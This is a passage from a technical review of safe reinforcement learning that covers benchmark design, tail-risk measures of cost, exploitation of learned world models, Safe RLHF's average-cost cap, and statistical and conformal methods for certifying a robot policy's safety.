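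Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a rule of thumb for some robots but object to it as a general test of safety, because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. They propose constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach instead, and designed their test tasks around costs.

### What the standard tests measure

Ray and colleagues used OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a series of targets, presses buttons or pushes a box. The robot is a simple point-like vehicle, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged walker. Its surroundings contain hazards (circles on the ground that it should not enter), fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. Their layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route. By default, the cost of a step is 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

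Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, adds robots and tasks, including locomotion tasks that reward a robot for moving forward and impose a cost for exceeding a speed limit. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms for single robots with a limit of 25 on average cost per episode. The algorithms exceeded that cost limit in only 4 of 48 results on locomotion tasks, but in more than half of the 160 results on navigation tasks. In both collections, the robot mainly receives readings of its own motion and nearby objects. *HASARD* (2025) adds tasks in which the agent has to judge danger from images.

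Hazards in Safety Gym have no physical effect, and Stooke and colleagues note that the episode continues to its limit of 1,000 steps even if the robot touches one. The robot can therefore drive through a hazard, collect more reward on the other side and learn from the experience, which it could not do if the hazard were a crater that trapped it.

The average cost also doesn't measure how many robots would be lost if the first contact were fatal. Suppose the average is 10 per episode. The robot might spend 10 steps in hazards in every episode, or all 1,000 steps in hazards in 1% of episodes and none in the rest. Both policies meet a limit of 25, but if contact were fatal, the first would lose a robot in every episode and the second in 1% of episodes. These tests can therefore show whether an algorithm controls the time spent in marked areas without showing whether it avoids states it could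 never leave.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring cost over all of training as well as the final policy's cost. The final policy can have a low cost even if many accidents happened during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many comparisons report only the final policy's reward and cost.

### A test in which a collision ends the run

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that comes closer to an unrecoverable error. A wheeled robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it is too close to an obstacle. If it gets closer still, that counts as a collision and the episode ends. The paper compares its method, VIA, with six others across ten navigation scenarios.

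| Method | What it limits | Episodes with a collision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 15.0% | Not reported |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 36.0% | 3.52 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR of cost | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| WCSAC | CVaR of cost | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| RCPO | Average cost | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| VIA | CVaR of cost | 1.7% | 1.52 |

Two of the constrained methods collided more often than TD3, which had no constraint. RCPO had the lowest average cost but not the fewest collisions, though its difference from VIA is smaller than the variation in either result. No more cost is added in an episode after a collision, so a robot that crashes early can have a low total. Counting collisions avoids this problem.

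### Costs in the worst tenth of episodes

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined how costs vary between episodes. It tested five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. The algorithms were CPO, FOCOPS (a simpler relative of CPO), and Lagrangian versions of three ordinary algorithms, SAC, TRPO and PPO. All five limit the average cost, and the budget was 25 per episode.

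Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes, and the average of its ten highest episode costs gave its conditional value at risk (CVaR) at α = 0.1. A policy counted as tail-safe if its CVaR was at most 25. In PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, the robot drives to a series of targets, with more obstacles in PointGoal2. In PointButton1, it presses buttons.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Reward | Average cost | Average of worst 10% | Multiple of budget |
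|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
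| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

No result was tail-safe, and costs in the worst tenth of episodes were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The 18.2 figure comes from a single training run of a policy that earned no reward. Only PointGoal1 has results for all five algorithms.

The study's title describes only one row of this table, CPO on PointGoal1. Its average cost there was 19, which is within the budget, but its worst tenth averaged 139. The other eight results exceeded the budget on average, so the usual measure, average cost, would already have shown the problem.

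A cap on the average cost per episode limits the tail only weakly. Costs are never negative, so if the average over all episodes is at most 25, the average over the worst tenth is at most 250. The cap would have to be 2.5 to guarantee that the worst tenth averages no more than 25.

### Stricter constraints on the navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs, each with a different configuration. They ran 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1.

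- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** The agent learns to predict whether it can avoid a violation from its current state. One version pursues reward only where it predicts that it can, and elsewhere concentrates on avoiding violations.
- **Budget in the state (4 runs).** As in Sauté RL, the agent observes how much of its budget remains, and a penalty replaces its reward once the budget runs out.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The multiplier responds to the high costs among the ten latest training episodes instead of to an estimate of the average.
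- **Tail estimates for each action (9 runs).** A network predicts the distribution of future costs after each action, and the agent pays a penalty based on the worst part of it.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, reward fell towards zero, while the worst-tenth average cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1 it stayed between 200 and 420. Among the methods that used a multiplier, only those with a multiplier close to zero kept a high reward, and their average costs were far over budget.

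With the tail-driven multiplier, one unlucky run can change the penalty sharply, because the worst 10% of ten episodes is a single episode. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) also adjusts the multiplier using the CVaR of recent episodes. The method had the lowest cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but the paper's main results are average costs, not tail costs. On one locomotion task the average was 3.57, so the worst tenth of episodes could have averaged as much as 35.7.

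### Why the locomotion tasks were easier

Tetteh and Fleming also tested OQ-SAC on four locomotion and four navigation tasks. The algorithm penalises the estimated CVaR of cost and explores optimistically by trying actions that might earn more reward or incur less cost than expected. They adapted it from an algorithm that McCarthy and colleagues designed to stop cautious agents from getting stuck. The table shows the reward, with the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes in brackets. Results are averages over three training runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.

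| Locomotion task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 (0) | 3,255 (597) | 3,146 (581) |
| Hopper | 877 (1.0) | 1,164 (97) | 517 (18) |
| Ant | 2,656 (0.9) | 2,909 (6.1) | 171 (15) |
| Walker2d | 1,617 (10.7) | 1,273 (6.8) | 551 (54) |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d it was tail-safe in four of five runs, and the fifth had a worst-tenth average of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d. None of the three algorithms was tail-safe on the four navigation tasks, where their average reward never exceeded 8 and their worst-tenth averages ranged from 76 to 475.

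Policies on HalfCheetah and Hopper could be tail-safe without the full OQ-SAC algorithm. OQ-SAC remained tail-safe when Tetteh and Fleming removed either its optimistic exploration or its special treatment of the tail. SAC-Lagrangian also produced tail-safe policies when they lowered its limit on average cost to 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, though they tried this with only one training run per setting. OQ-SAC uses a fixed multiplier that they chose for each task, so it is closer to a hand-set penalty than to a cap that the algorithm enforces.

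The proposed explanation is that an algorithm can control the tail of the cost distribution when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In 200 test episodes per task, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, with high rewards on both. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

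By definition, a tail-safe policy has to keep at least 91 of 100 episodes within the budget, because if ten or more exceed it, the worst ten must average more than the budget. The navigation agents could not do this while still earning reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may occupy places the robot needs to cross. A running robot, by contrast, can slow down anywhere to stay within the speed limit.

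To test this, they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, training once for each number. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27, while the average over the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With 16 hazards, the reward fell to 7 and the worst-tenth average reached 397. The run with two hazards did not fit the pattern. It earned no reward and kept 94% of episodes within budget, but its worst tenth still averaged 116. Even one hazard was too many to keep the worst episodes safe, so the experiment did not find a number of hazards at which navigation becomes controllable.

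At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, and none did on any navigation task. This doesn't establish that navigation tasks like these are impossible to make safe, because the two groups differ in more than where the hazards are. Training time may also matter. The main runs lasted at most a million steps, or about 1,000 full-length episodes, whereas Stooke and colleagues trained for 40 million steps on one of the harder Safety Gym tasks. Most results also rest on three training runs, with ten episodes in each estimate of the tail.

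These figures measure repeated exposure to danger, not the probability of a single disaster. The average over the worst tenth can reach 455 only because the robot can keep touching hazards for hundreds of steps.

### Language models under a cap

Developers have used the same Lagrangian method to train language models, and Ji and colleagues cite evidence that it can make them less toxic. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and coworkers asked people to compare pairs of answers, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They used the judgments to train one model that predicts reward and another that predicts cost. They then trained the language model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost under a cap, updating the multiplier during training. An episode here is one answer to one prompt, and the cap applies to the average over prompts. Many harmless answers can therefore offset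 a few very harmful ones, just as safe episodes offset dangerous ones in the robot tasks.

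## What goes wrong when the model of the environment or the cost is learned

Safe RLHF caps the cost that a neural network predicts for an answer, not the harm the answer does. A robot that plans with a learned model has a similar weakness, because it avoids only the dangers that the model predicts. Because the agent uses these predictions to choose what to do, their errors do not simply average out.

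### Plans that depend on the model's mistakes

Suppose a rover compares 100 routes that all have a true risk of 5%. Its model estimates each risk with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2 percentage points. The lowest of 100 such estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too low, so the route that looks safest has an estimated risk of about zero. Although the estimates are right on average, the rover picks the route whose risk it underestimates most. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, calls this problem model exploitation, in which a policy relies on transitions that the model misestimates and earns returns in the model that it cannot earn in reality.

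*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. Unless the learned model ranks all policies correctly, or rates them all as equally good, some policy will score higher than another under the model but perform worse in reality. This is true even among nearly optimal policies.

The size of such reversals can be limited, however. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 points, and let d be the model's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. The paper guarantees that the model and reality never prefer opposite policies by more than ε points each, provided the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

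H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)].

For ε = 1, an error of d = 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and d = 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times as far requires a model about 100 times as accurate. Even then, a one-point reversal could hide a 1% chance of losing all the reward available over 100 steps.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested planning with a learned model on the PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 navigation tasks, but ended each run at the first violation. For PointGoal1, Younger trained the model on about 880,000 recorded steps and also trained a network to estimate the distance to the nearest violation. The planner optimised the next ten steps in the model, carried out the first action and planned again.

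With no safety margin, the planner certified 97% of its plans as safe in the model, yet the robot failed in 57% of episodes. Without a margin, a plan that barely avoids a hazard counts as safe, so a slight overestimate of the distance is enough to cause contact. A margin of 0.5 metres cut the failure rate to 7%, but the average return was only 0.6, compared with 1.9 for a margin of 0.1 metres.

On PointGoal2, failures fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% with 0.5 metres. At that width, the planner often found no acceptable plan near its current one. Across the tests with a margin, at least 93% of failures followed a plan that the model had predicted to be unsafe, so Younger suggests handing control to a fallback controller when the planner finds no safe plan.

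A more general remedy is to be pessimistic about whatever the model has not learned. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes MOReL, a 2020 method that replaces highly uncertain transitions with moves to an absorbing state. This pessimism is the opposite of R-MAX's optimism, and it works only if the agent can detect where its model is uncertain.

### When the truth lies outside the belief

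An agent's measure of uncertainty itself depends on assumptions. Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee holds only under the rover's belief, and SBSRL requires at least one of its sampled models to be close to the truth. SafeMDP needs a correct bound on how rough the safety function is.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested how a wrong roughness bound affects SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine's settings by trying only those it estimates to be safe. Like SafeMDP, SafeOpt makes this estimate with a Gaussian process. The paper ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function, with three ways of setting the margin.

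| Basis for the margin | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Correct roughness bound | 0 |
| Roughness bound of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |
| Two standard deviations, a common rule of thumb | 2,862 |

The first two versions were meant to fail in at most 100 of 10,000 runs (1%). The second, which used the wrong bound, failed more than 13 times as often.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no way to derive a reliable roughness bound from what they know about a machine. Choosing a very large bound to be safe can stop the algorithm from exploring. Their alternative, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to decide what to try next. For safety it relies on two simpler limits, one on how fast the safety value changes with distance, which SafeMDP also uses, and one on the measurement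 error. In the earlier rover example, where the value changes by at most 2 per square, a reading of 5 with an error of up to 0.5 guarantees a value of at least 4.5 at that square, 2.5 one square away and 0.5 two squares away. These limits can still be wrong, but an engineer can often work them out from physics or a detailed simulation.

Designers can also assume that errors are independent when they are correlated. Suppose five models each have a 1% chance of missing a hazard. If they err independently, the probability that all five miss it is one in ten billion. But if they all learned from recordings that contain no loose sand, they may all miss that hazard at the same time, and the probability is still 1%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of such common failures where components share data or internal representations in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models used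 for decisions. Collecting data under different conditions might help, but training more models on the same recordings does not.

### Forgetting what a catastrophe looks like

Estimating danger requires examples of failure, and a good policy produces very few. Suppose an agent trains only on its latest million steps. If it crashes once every 10,000 steps, that data contains about 100 crashes. Once it improves to one crash per million steps, the data contains about one crash, and sometimes none. The agent may then stop predicting danger in states it had learned to avoid, return to them and crash again.

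*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) described this cycle, and *Trial without Error* (2017) reported the forgetting in an agent that had mastered the video game Pong. The agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

The usual remedy is to store failures separately. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a network to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for the next few steps. Every training batch contains a fixed share of unsafe examples, however rare failures have become. This prevents the network from forgetting failures but distorts the probabilities it predicts. If failures make up 0.1% of experience and half of the training batch, a network that fits the batch perfectly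 will assign a risk of about 91% to a state whose true risk is 1%. Its output can still rank states by danger, but the designer has to correct for the sampling before comparing it with a cap on risk.

Stored failures don't provide examples of new kinds of failure. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that an estimator often learns only from the actions of a cautious safety policy. If that policy never touches a bag on a table, the estimator has little data for evaluating another policy that drags the bag. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent explored with a pretrained safety policy ready to take over. It made no mistakes in three runs with the best safety policy but more than 25 with the worst. In a pole-balancing task, every mistake occurred after the safety policy had taken over, because the switch came too late.

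Crashes can also bias the remaining data. Some methods learn which goals an agent can reach by looking at where it went later in each recorded run. If two routes lead surviving robots to the same places but half the robots on one route crash, the recorded destinations look the same for both routes, because the crashed robots have none. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) shows that this makes the estimates too high and corrects them for the share of future time lost to crashes.

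Near misses are another source of evidence. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on road safety, recommends learning from events such as following too closely or reacting late, which are far more common than crashes. This works when crashes develop gradually from the same causes as the near misses, but a failure that comes without warning, such as a sudden bridge collapse, provides no near misses to learn from.

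### Hazards that the cost leaves out

Even a lot of data on crashes does not help if the cost function does not count them. In one of Younger's two tasks, touching a vase had no cost, while in the other it ended the episode as a failure. The same behaviour could therefore give a robot a perfect safety record on the first task and make it fail the second.

Training can also produce a model that omits a hazard. Wang and colleagues note that some models learn to predict only what the task requires. A model trained to predict deliveries may not represent a vase, because the vase does not affect whether a parcel arrives.

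If the learned model omits a hazard, lowering the cost cap can make the agent less safe. Suppose a rover must choose one of three routes, and its model omits loose sand.

| Route | Reward | Predicted risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past a crater | 8 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Across loose sand | 5 | 0 | 20% |
| Along firm ground | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a cap of 1%, the rover drives past the crater. If its owner lowers the cap to 0.1%, the rover crosses the sand instead, and its true risk rises from 0.5% to 20%.

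The result on model exploitation also applies to learned rewards. Since a cost is a reward with the sign reversed, a learned cost will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also restates a more encouraging result by Skalse and coworkers (2022). For a finite list of policies, apart from special cases, there is always some imperfect reward function that ranks no pair in the wrong order. This favours choosing from a short list of policies that people can inspect, though it does not show that any particular learned cost is harmless.

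Requiring the agent to be able to return home covers some hazards that nobody listed, but a rover that plans its return with the same faulty terrain model it used on the way out will misjudge the sand on the way back too. The best check on a learned cost is evidence from outside the system. Wang and colleagues stress that a learned evaluator is informative only if it is independent enough of what it evaluates and covers the conditions of actual use.

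### The same view, different risks

An agent may have an accurate cost function and still lack the information it needs to avoid harm. Suppose firm and sandy slopes look identical to a rover's camera. Firm slopes are harmless, but 5% of slopes are sandy, and each of those has a 40% chance of trapping the rover. An unfamiliar slope therefore has a 2% chance of trapping it, so a policy that drives onto every such slope satisfies a cap of 2% per slope. More pictures will not help distinguish them, because 2% is the correct risk given the picture.

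The rover could learn more from its recent history. Suppose sandy slopes occur together, and the rover's wheels slipped on the last slope. Wheels slip on 80% of sandy slopes and 10% of firm ones, so if the next slope has the same surface, the probability that it is sandy rises from 5% to about 30%, and the risk from 2% to about 12%. A planner that uses only the current picture cannot take the slip into account.

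Memory is therefore the standard remedy, but the agent must remember the right things. Wang and colleagues warn that two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but require different actions to stay safe. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle that has passed out of view, predicts a clear path and has too little time to stop. A designer can train the memory to predict hazards as well as reward, or make the robot slow down when its view is blocked. Younger avoids the problem by assuming that each observation contains everything the planner needs, including the distance to the nearest hazard.

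### Starting from different states

A policy can also exceed its cap when runs start in different states than the designer expected. Suppose a rover has a risk of 0.5% from ordinary landing sites and 30% from rough ones. If 1% of landings are on rough ground, the overall risk is about 0.8%, which is within a cap of 1%. If 5% are, the risk rises to about 2%, even though neither the policy nor the terrain has changed.

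Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright under limits on its energy use and its time underwater. When the pendulum usually started near the top, the best policy could use a lot of force in other positions because the pendulum rarely reached them. That policy broke the energy limit under most other starting distributions.

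When the transition probabilities are known, checking an existing policy is easy. Its expected cost is the average of its costs from each starting state, weighted by how often runs begin there. Finding how much reward a new policy could earn is harder because it normally requires solving the CMDP again. Tercan and Ozay derive three upper bounds on the best achievable value.

The tightest uses the dual of Altman's linear program. Its solution consists of a multiplier λ and a value φ(s) for each state. The starting distribution μ appears in the dual's objective but not in its constraints, so the old solution still satisfies the constraints when μ changes to μ₁. Since the dual is a minimisation, any solution that satisfies its constraints gives an upper bound on the best value:

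V*(μ₁) ≤ Σₛ μ₁(s)φ(s) + λq.

The perturbation bound multiplies the size of the shift in the starting distribution by a constant computed from the old solution. The concavity bound combines the best values from every individual starting state. Tercan and Ozay compared the two bounds on 100 random CMDPs with 100 states each. The table shows the median gap between each bound and the true best value. A shift of 0 means the old and new starting distributions are the same, and 1 means they don't overlap.

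| Bound | CMDPs to solve | Shift of 0.25–0.5 | Shift of 0.5–0.75 | Shift of 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | 0.014% | 0.048% | 0.297% |
| Perturbation | 1 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Concavity | 101 | 9.0% | 18.7% | 61.2% |

An owner can use the dual bound to decide whether replanning is worthwhile. If the old policy still meets its caps and its value is close to the bound, a new policy can improve on it only slightly. In the pendulum test, estimating how often three policies remained both acceptable and nearly optimal took 0.03 seconds with the bound, compared with about 16 minutes by solving every problem again.

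Planning for a wide range of starting states is a partial remedy. The pendulum policy designed for a uniform starting distribution stayed within its limits and close to optimal for 51% of randomly chosen distributions, compared with 33% for the policy designed for starts near the top. All these bounds assume that only the starting distribution changes, so they don't apply if the transition probabilities change too.

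### How many clean episodes a cap requires

Testing the finished policy in the real environment avoids relying on a learned model. If the risk per episode is p, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the risk, which is approximately

p ≤ 3/n.

A cap of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 episodes without a failure. If each takes an hour, a single robot would need almost three and a half years of continuous testing. If one episode fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

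Many acceptable policies would fail this test. A policy with half the permitted risk has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a policy would need a risk of about 1.7 in a million per episode, nearly 60 times lower than the cap.

The result applies only to the policy and environment tested. After a learning update, a change of sensors or a move to new terrain, the earlier episodes come from a different system, so the count starts again. An agent that updates its policy every day would never complete the test unless its designer could prove that the updates do not increase the risk.

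*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes two common ways to reduce testing. Importance sampling tests mostly in conditions where failures are likely, then adjusts for how rare those conditions are. If all failures happen in storms, and storms affect one episode in 1,000, an overall risk of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a 10% risk in a storm. Then 29 storm episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the overall risk is below 1 in 10,000. But this assumes that the other 999 episodes are harmless, which the test does not check. Extrapolation estimates the frequency of extreme events from less extreme ones, so it depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data.

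### Conformal reachability analysis

Test runs can also show how far to trust a learned model. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use them to calculate error bounds for the model and then check whether the agent could leave the safe set within those bounds:

1. Train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
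2. Run the finished policy in the real environment 1,000 times and compare each run with the model's predictions.
3. Choose error bounds, one for each time step, that should contain an entire new run with a probability of at least 90%.
4. From a new starting state, predict the next K steps and draw a region around each predicted state, using the error bound for that step.
5. Accept the starting state if none of these regions contains an unsafe state.
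6. Repeat this for 2,000 starting states and calculate a lower bound on the probability of staying safe.

Step 3 uses conformal prediction, which works by ranking errors. If 1,000 old runs and one new run come from the same distribution, the new run's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. A bound equal to the 901st smallest old error therefore has about a 90% chance of covering the new run's error, whatever the distribution of errors.

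Errors at different steps of a run may be strongly correlated. One solution divides the 10% allowance among the steps. With 50 steps, each gets 0.2%, and its bound is the second largest of the 1,000 errors at that step. The other solution ranks whole runs by their largest weighted error. Neither requires the steps to be independent, and the two gave almost the same result in most of the experiments.

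If v is the share of starting states accepted in step 5, the final bound is

P(safe for K steps) ≥ (v − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95.

The 0.03 accounts for testing only 2,000 starting states, and is calculated as √(ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 2,000)). The factor of 0.9 comes from the error bounds, and the 0.95 from the chance that the sample of starting states is unrepresentative. Even if all 2,000 pass, the certified probability of safety is only about 83%.

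Ma and colleagues also use the error bounds during training, to reward policies whose predicted regions stay within the safe set. They compared their algorithm, ReCORS, with five others on seven tasks. In pole balancing, ReCORS gave a high certified probability of safety for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the others gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On some drone tasks, other algorithms matched its certified safety, but mainly by keeping the drone almost still. On other tasks, some algorithms earned more reward than ReCORS, but with much worse safety.

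Counting failures can give a much stronger guarantee for a finished policy than conformal reachability. If the 1,000 calibration runs contained no failures, the 3/n rule would limit the risk to 0.3% with 95% confidence, far below the certificate's 17%. Certifying a risk of 1 in 10,000 with conformal reachability would take at least 10,000 calibration runs, plus billions of starting states to make the sampling allowance small enough. Conformal reachability has the advantage of showing which starting states and time steps cause trouble, so the designer can use it to improve the policy.

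The method works without smooth or deterministic dynamics, but new runs must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so a new policy or a change in the environment requires new calibration. The theorem also assumes 90% coverage from each starting state, while standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. If 10% of runs start on ice, the bounds could fail on all of those and still cover 90% overall. Ma and colleagues say the most important open problem is the assumption that the agent observes the full state.

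### CAPSULE

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to correct actions while the agent is still learning. The method first trains several networks on a million recorded transitions and averages their predictions. Before each action, it checks whether the predicted next state is far enough from the safety limit, with a margin for uncertainty. If not, it changes the action just enough to meet that condition.

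On three simulated walking and running tasks with speed limits, CAPSULE had fewer violations than three algorithms that cap expected cost. Its reward was generally comparable, though one of those algorithms had higher reward on two tasks while violating the speed limit far more often.

However, CAPSULE's safety margin depends only on the average noise that the networks predict, not on how much they disagree. If one network predicts a speed of 1 and another predicts 3, each with a margin of 0.1, CAPSULE would use a prediction of 2 with a margin of 0.1. It would then allow the action under a limit of 2.5, even though the prediction of 3 may be right. If no action satisfies the safety condition, the method relaxes the condition and acts anyway.
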